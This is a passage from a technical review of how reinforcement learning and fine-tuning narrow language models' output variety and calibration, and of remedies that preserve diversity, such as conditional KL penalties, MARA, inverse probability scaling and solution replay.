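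In the other half of their study, Lake and colleagues tested whether a base model can imitate an aligned one. They gave the Llama 2 base model a prompt containing suitable examples and a summary of the aligned chat model's answer. The closest of the base model's five replies shared about as many words with the chat model's reply as two chat replies typically share with each other (0.33 against 0.34 on the open-ended requests). The summary supplied much of the content, and picking the best of five raised the base model's score. Even taken at face value, the result shows that the base model can behave like the aligned model, but not that the aligned model can still behave like the base model.

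### When prompts stop working

If an answer is only hidden, an explicit request should bring it out. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that enough one-sided training can make such requests fail. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 models towards one end at a time, and tested them on unseen questions throughout training.

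The models soon favoured the trained side by default, as the training intended. More gradually, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. Some partly trained models would no longer choose the opposing option from a list but could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with further training.

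Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too, so the problem was seldom a refusal to comply. The training data favoured one side's answers, which explains the shift in default answers. But nothing in the data required the models to stop recognising the other side's answers, so that loss is a side effect.

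Fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to follow the opposing view, and mostly left their default answers in place. This doesn't settle whether the distinction had survived, because the answers to those questions label which response is individualist and which is collectivist, so the training itself supplied the missing distinction. The questions contain no practice in following instructions, however, so that part of the ability had probably survived. A stronger test would also train a comparable model that had never learned the distinction on the same questions. If the original model needed far fewer examples to relearn the distinction, it must have kept some of it.

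### Restoring calibration with labels

Calibration raises the same difficulty. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) recommend supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore a model's calibration. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained with reinforcement learning, on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and they measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

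| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly produced the best confidence estimates, both in their size and in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. But Xie, Liu and Yao did not measure the base model, so we can't tell from these figures whether 0.034 is a return to its calibration or an improvement on it. The training data also contained correctness labels marking when "Yes" is the right judgement, and a model that had lost every trace of its original calibration could still learn a new one from them.

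The labels can't explain everything, though, because they cover only the training questions. To judge its answer to a new question, the model must use something it already computes. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly after SFT, from 54.2% to 52.5%, but AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, which means the model got better at telling which of its answers were right. Rescaling can't have caused this, because it doesn't change the AUROC. The most natural explanation is that the starting model already computed useful signs of uncertainty and SFT taught it to use them. It is unknown whether those signs date from pretraining.

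The starting model's confidence shows how a distinction can be hidden. Nearly all its confidence scores were close to zero or one, but they still ranked its answers fairly well (AUROC 0.829). Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looks up extra information whenever confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so the model gave a confidence between those values on fewer than 6% of questions. After SFT, it did so on about 82%.

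Probes test for signs of uncertainty directly in a network's internal activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe on the activations just before the answer was far better calibrated than reasoning models' stated confidence, across two model families and four sets of factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared simple and complex probes on five open models, with 600 training examples for each subject. The linear probes were the best calibrated, which suggests that the information can be extracted from the activations with little further computation.

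Probes need correctness labels too, but a weighted sum fitted to a few hundred examples can't store the answers to thousands of new questions, so the information it uses must come from the model. These results are therefore good evidence that reasoning models hold more information about their own reliability than they express. They don't rule out a loss, because a probe on the tuned model alone doesn't show how well the same probe would have worked before training. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) warns that a probe may need retraining after a model is fine-tuned, because the information in the activations can change. Comparing probes trained separately on the model before and after reward training would measure that change.

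On a mathematics test, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. It also did not detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently. If a model has become equally sure of a true answer and a false one, its activations may contain no difference between them for a probe to detect.

### Putting the old weights back

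Anyone with both the base and tuned weights can combine them. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced a block of consecutive layers in a tuned model with the same layers from its base version. To choose the block, they asked the model for random digits or letters within a given range, such as a number from 0 to 5. They measured how much probability went to valid answers and how evenly it was spread among them, then picked the block that gave the most even spread while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's validity. The chosen block had 6 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

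They report that the same hybrids, without further training, gave substantially more varied output in creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematical reasoning, and that quality remained high. On the random-character task, for each tuned model, some hybrid did better on validity or variety and at least as well on the other. Following the instructions therefore did not require losing all of that variety. But the search covered every possible block, so small advantages could be due to chance.

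A simpler method averages all the base model's weights with the tuned model's. When Zhang, Wang and Soh optimised the mixture on the same task, the best average used 85% base weights for Llama, 50% for Qwen and 90% for Gemma. For Llama and Gemma, a small step from the base towards the tuned weights was enough to follow these simple instructions, and the rest of the change made the answers more uniform.

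Neither method shows that the tuned model had retained the variety, because $E$ now includes the base weights, which contain every distinction the base model held. The results do show that the remaining tuned layers can still pass variety on to the output, so the narrowing depends heavily on particular layers. It remains unclear whether the hybrid restores the base model's proportions, because the random-character task rewards an even spread. A hybrid that gave six digits equally often would get full marks even if the base model had strongly preferred one of them.

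Recovery is harder without the base weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows how to reconstruct those weights almost exactly, but only when several separately tuned versions of one model are available. An outsider with a single released model has much less information to use.

### Who still has the distinction?

A developer who keeps the base weights has lost nothing permanently. If the tuned model always suggests coffee, the developer can sample the base model to measure how often it suggests tea. The developer can also filter wrong answers out of the base model's samples, which keeps the original proportions among the right ones, or restart training with a different method.

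None of this helps someone who has only the tuned model. A researcher who uses a chat service to estimate how opinion divides usually gets text without probabilities. If twenty replies are identical, the base model could have been split 60:40 between two answers or have put nearly all its probability on one. The researcher can ask the tuned model to list other answers and estimate their probabilities, but has no base model to check the numbers against. Users of open models can make that comparison if the developer also publishes the base version, but they first have to know that something is missing, and then work with a model that follows instructions poorly.

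## Can training be changed so that ignored distinctions survive?

Several changes to reward training keep more variety among good answers, but only some of them keep the distinctions the model started with. A KL penalty is meant to keep equally good answers in their original proportions. Other methods push every good answer towards the same probability, which overwrites those proportions. Others only keep total entropy high, regardless of which outputs the probability is spread across. The table shows the result each approach would ideally produce when the reference policy splits its correct answers 60:30:10.

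| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Keep the proportions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Spread probability evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Keep entropy high | no particular split | | |

These remedies also test the explanations for the loss. If a method removes one suspected cause and changes nothing else, and variety survives, that cause probably mattered. But most of these methods change several things at once.

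### Keeping the old proportions

At the exact optimum, a KL penalty of any strength preserves the reference policy's probability ratio between equally rewarded answers. In practice, a weak penalty hardly slows the drift that gradient training causes, so a developer who relies on the penalty has to make it strong. A strong penalty also limits accuracy, most of all on hard questions. With $\beta=0.3$ and rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by about 28. That raises accuracy from 50% to 97% on one question, but only from 1% to 22% on a harder one.

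Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that leaves accuracy alone. Their conditional KL measures only how far the distribution among correct answers has moved:

$$K=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones incurs no penalty, as long as the probability of every right answer grows by the same factor. An exact optimiser would therefore always answer correctly and keep the 6:3:1 split among the right answers, however strong the penalty.

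The penalty uses the sample estimate of excess loss described earlier. For each of the $N$ correct responses in a group of $G$, the algorithm takes the log-ratio of its current probability to its reference probability and subtracts the average:

$$d_i=\ln\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i)},\qquad c_i=d_i-\frac1N\sum_{j\ \text{correct}}d_j.$$

It then lowers the reward of response $i$ by $\beta c_i$. Suppose the collapsed policy from the earlier example, which splits its correct answers 95:4:1, produces a group with two As, one B and some mistakes. A is 2.8 times as likely as under the reference policy ($d=1.03$), and B is about a quarter as likely ($d=-1.45$). The average $d$ over the three correct responses is 0.20, so the reward for each A falls by $0.83\beta$ and the reward for B rises by $1.65\beta$. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a group with $n$ correct responses, the average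 effect on the update is the gradient of $K$ multiplied by $(n-1)/G$.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using the ordinary and conditional KL penalties at several strengths. A conditional penalty of strength 1 protected the distribution among correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty of strength 0.3, and it consistently reached higher accuracy. The advantage lasted through 20 passes over the data. The conditional penalty also gave a higher pass@k than an ordinary penalty of similar strength, including on problems much harder than those in training. Each setting had only one run, and the main measure of variety was the entropy among correct answers, which can't show whether their probabilities were reordered. Still, the result suggests that the ordinary penalty reduces accuracy more than is necessary to protect variety.

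A conditional KL penalty does not preserve every distinction. Huang and colleagues explain that a model uses the same parameters for many responses, so an update that improves one answer also changes others. The penalty can oppose these changes, but if one parameter controls the tone of every reply, no value of that parameter can both satisfy a reward for formality on some prompts and keep an even mix of formal and informal replies on the rest.

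The estimator also gives no signal unless a group contains at least two correct responses. The experiments sampled four responses per prompt, so a problem with a 10% success rate would get a signal from only about 5% of its groups. Yet rare methods may matter most on such problems. The penalty does not cover wrong answers, so a model could replace hesitant mistakes with confident ones without increasing the penalty. Because the ratios compare whole texts, the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as shorter explanations of the same proof.

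### Other measures of distance

The standard penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, so an answer the policy has almost stopped giving adds almost nothing to the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have neglected the alternatives. They propose using other f-divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ, to stop pass@k from falling during RLVR.

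The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, belongs to this family and averages over the reference policy's responses. In the simplified model with one logit per answer, it changes each logit at the rate

$$\beta\,\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)-p_i\big).$$

If C has a reference probability of 5%, the upward push on C stays close to $0.05\beta$ even when the policy gives C almost no probability. Under the standard penalty, the push shrinks along with C's probability, so C recovers slowly once it has become rare.

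GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under either penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded answers. But the forward KL also leaves more probability on wrong answers. In the earlier example, where half of the reference policy's answers are the mistake D, the standard optimum at $\beta=0.1$ gives D a probability of 0.005%, while the forward KL optimum gives it 4.8%. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, reports a similar drawback in practice. Replacing or weakening the usual penalty can raise pass@k, but it often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1.

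### Giving every good answer the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues regard the reference policy's proportions as a bias and change the reward to remove them. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold $\tau$ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one most likely under the reference policy as an anchor, $z$. Every answer below the threshold keeps its reward. Every answer at or above it gets

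$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,\big(\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

A good answer gets a larger bonus the less likely it was under the reference policy, and at the optimum the bonus exactly cancels that difference in likelihood. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1.35 and C gets 1.90. The optimal policy then gives A, B and C a probability of 31% each and D the remaining 7%. The bonuses are tiny when the penalty is weak. At $\beta=0.001$, C's bonus is less than 0.002.

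GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA made language models' output more varied without lowering its quality, on tasks with and without automatic checks. It did the same for a model that designs molecules.

The formula gives every answer above the threshold the anchor's reward, so it discards any differences in reward among them. This prevents a 51:49 preference from turning into near-certainty, but it also removes an 80:20 preference if both answers pass. For tasks without an automatic check, the threshold is an upper percentile of the rewards in a batch, so the developer's choice of percentile determines which differences in quality the policy learns.

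MARA moves the optimum but does not strengthen the pull towards it. In the simplified equations, with the collapsed 95:4:1 policy and $\beta=0.001$, the log-ratio of A to B still grows at about 0.095 per unit of time, the same rate as with an ordinary penalty. If MARA preserves variety in a real run with so weak a penalty, the single-choice model must leave out something that affects that run.

Sinha and colleagues act on the drift itself. They cancel the extra reinforcement of common answers by dividing each reward by the answer's probability. Their method, inverse probability scaling, estimates that probability by the answer's share $\hat p(o)$ of the sampled group:

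$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat p(o),\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ stops the reward of a very rare answer from becoming enormous. With exact probabilities, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k.$$

Starting from the reference policy in the example, A's logit rises at 0.10 per unit of time, B's at 0.55 and C's at 0.85, while D's falls at 1.5. Under ordinary training, by contrast, A's logit rises fastest. The changes stop when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, with A, B and C at one third each and D at zero.

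On HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks a model to find all the hypotheses that fit some evidence, the method recovered far more of the valid answers than GRPO with a KL penalty:

| Share of valid answers found | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

In a drug-discovery task with a strict quality threshold, it found 1,580 distinct molecules, compared with 418 for an established method.

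The group estimate is a weak point. An answer with 1% probability is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and a missing answer gets no boost. With groups of four, the method recovered only 18% of the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO. Larger groups did not consistently improve recovery. At the clipping threshold used for the best result, recovery was 44% with 16 samples per group, 26% with 32 and 42% with 64.

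Making probability proportional to reward also requires a reward with a meaningful zero. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 lead to a 2:1 split, but adding 1 to both changes the split to 4:3. A pass-or-fail check has a natural zero, but a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful. Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. designed their entropy-based remedies for comparison-based rewards.

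Someone also has to decide which responses count as the same answer. In their grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues counted each of the two goals as one answer. The trained policy reached both goals about equally often, but used only a few of the many paths to each. MARA has the opposite problem because it treats every text as a separate answer. If one proof can be worded in a hundred ways and another in ten, giving every wording the same probability favours the first proof by ten to one.

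### Holding entropy at its starting level

Petrenko and colleagues control entropy without identifying answers at all. Their first method, REPO, adjusts the advantage of each token:

$$A_{\mathrm{REPO}}(a)=A(a)-\beta\,L(a),$$

where $L(a)$ is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability. A likely token gets less credit and an unlikely one gets more. In the version they tested, $\beta$ equals $\zeta\,|A(a)|$, so the correction grows with the size of the advantage. A controller doubles $\zeta$ when entropy falls below its starting level and halves it when entropy rises above. If $\zeta$ becomes very small, the controller can reverse its sign and push entropy down.

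Their second method, ADAPO, adjusts clipping instead. It starts from DAPO's upper limit of 0.28 on the growth of a token's probability in one round. When entropy is too low, it raises the limit by 5%, up to 0.32, which lets rare tokens grow faster. When entropy is too high, it lowers the limit, down to 0.2.

Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modified on AppWorld's simulated apps and on competition mathematics. The models were also easier to train further. After training on one of these tasks with GRPO, a model learned poorly when the researchers switched it to the other, while a model trained with REPO kept exploring and learned more. This supports the view that entropy collapse harms later learning, but it doesn't show which distinctions the later training needed.

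The best AppWorld result came from a simpler change that used neither controller. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RLOO and float16 arithmetic completed 79% of the normal tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Avoiding reused samples and rounding errors thus worked better than counteracting the entropy loss afterwards, which fits the evidence that reused samples and rounding errors both contribute to that loss.

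A controller that holds entropy at its starting level does not protect ignored distinctions, because very different splits of probability can have the same entropy. REPO can also keep variety that lowers reward, because it reduces the penalty on rare mistakes as well as increasing the credit for rare successes.

### Replaying solutions the model has found

Another remedy stores correct answers as the policy finds them and keeps training on them, so the policy can retain a solution without finding it again. D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built five sets of problems with several valid solutions each, and a checker that determines whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. The tasks include colouring a graph, solving an equation by choosing a series of operations (MathIR) and picking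 ingredients that meet nutritional limits (PantryPlan).

All correct answers earn the same reward, so the tests come close to isolating excess loss. Diversity here is the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions. If the correct answers split 6:3:1 among three solutions, that chance is 0.54. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, training with GRPO or Dr. GRPO (a version that does not divide by the spread of rewards) removed about 99% of this diversity on average. Larger models lost between 51% and 65%. Only problems with at least two correct answers count, so the averages cover somewhat different problems before and after training, but that difference does not easily explain such a large fall.

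For each prompt, the replay method stores one example of every correct solution it has seen, up to 16. Alongside the usual reward updates, it minimises

$$L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{e\in B}\frac{\ln\pi(e)}{|e|},$$

where $B$ is the set of stored examples and $|e|$ is the length of an example in tokens. A solution found once gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. Replay therefore pushes towards an even split, though it doesn't guarantee one.

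d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with KL penalties of six strengths, from 0.001 to 0.3, on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the strongest penalty on two of the tasks.

| | Diversity, KL | Pass@8, KL | Diversity, replay | Pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.93 | 83% | 0.56 | 80% |
| MathIR | 0.10 | 21% | 0.04 | 82% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model was already varied, with a diversity of 0.91. The KL penalty preserved that diversity without reducing accuracy, while replay lost more than a third of it. On MathIR, the same penalty prevented most of the learning. Replay gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the penalties in graph colouring, but the penalty did better on a Python task. How well a KL penalty works thus depends on how varied the starting model is, while how well replay works depends on which solutions the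 model finds during training.

Replay also changed the outcome for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each setting was run once, using MaxRL, a reward method that gives correct answers more weight when they are rare.

| | Pass@8, no replay | Pass@8, replay | Diversity, no replay | Diversity, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 63% | 81% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Graph colouring | 40% | 82% | 0.06 | 0.35 |
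| MathIR | 0% | 74% | undefined | 0.02 |
| PantryPlan | 76% | 78% | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On MathIR, the model began with a pass@8 of 23%, and training without replay completely destroyed its ability to solve the problems. Replay rescued its accuracy but hardly any variety, so higher accuracy does not show that distinctions have survived. Part of replay's benefit comes from extra training on correct answers. In the smaller model's graph-colouring runs without replay, only 14% of groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the other 86% produced no update.

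In a narrower comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency by changing only the replay weights, so that solutions found more often got more practice. Equal weights produced 0.32 more distinct solutions per prompt in eight attempts than frequency-based weights did, with no detectable difference in accuracy. This is better evidence for the frequency explanation than the success of inverse probability scaling, which adds no extra practice but changes both the drift and the optimum. In their tests, GAPO, another method that favours solutions that are rare within the current group, raised diversity by 0.65 on PantryPlan but not at all on the Python task, where the groups presumably contained few alternatives to favour.

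On ordinary mathematics tests, the checker doesn't distinguish between derivations, so replay stores only one solution per problem, but it still helped. Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 on the AMC23 competition problems from 88% to 77%, and adding replay raised it to 85%. MaxRL reached 85% without replay. Replay and MaxRL both strengthen the signal from problems the model rarely solves, which fits the explanation that pass@k falls because training on easy problems displaces the methods needed for hard ones.

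The gains may not carry over to open-ended work. When the researchers trained a model on eight programming problems written by people, replay raised the share of correct samples during training by only 1.4 percentage points. Essays and advice have no checker that can determine whether two replies differ in substance, and a learned judge might let paraphrases be stored as separate solutions.

### Should the old proportions survive?

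A penalty that preserves the proportions of different kinds of correct answers also preserves undesirable proportions. Suppose 40% of a model's correct answers rely on a lucky shortcut that the checker can't detect. A conditional KL penalty would discourage a shift from the shortcut to sound reasoning, just as it discourages a collapse onto one proof.

Some proportions in a model's outputs reflect only how often something appears in the training text. A model may recommend an outdated software library four times out of five because most web pages about the subject predate the library's replacement. Both libraries pass the tests, so the reward doesn't change the ratio. The training text also reflects its writers' prejudices. If nearly all the surgeons in a model's stories are men, and the stories receive equal rewards, holding the model to its old probabilities will preserve that imbalance.

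An even split between answers can also discard evidence. A 60:30:10 split between three possible dates for a historical event might reflect the weight of the evidence, and giving each date a third would lose that information. d'Aliberti and colleagues add that more solutions are not always better, because a solution can pass a check and still be risky or costly. Sinha and colleagues warn that methods for preserving diversity can preserve harmful or poor outputs if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

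When a developer knows which proportions are wrong, the reference policy is a good place to fix them. For example, if the reference policy is fine-tuned on stories with a better mix of surgeons, a KL penalty will then help preserve that mix. When one answer is more likely to be correct than another, the reward already distinguishes them on average, and preserving the model's uncertainty requires a calibration reward instead.

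Many of the proportions a model learns in pretraining have never been examined, and developers can either preserve these or let further training change them. Drift towards the most common answer is a poor way to correct a prejudice, because it usually strengthens whatever the model already favoured. If 80% of the surgeons a model describes are men, drift is more likely to raise that share to 100% than to lower it to 50%.
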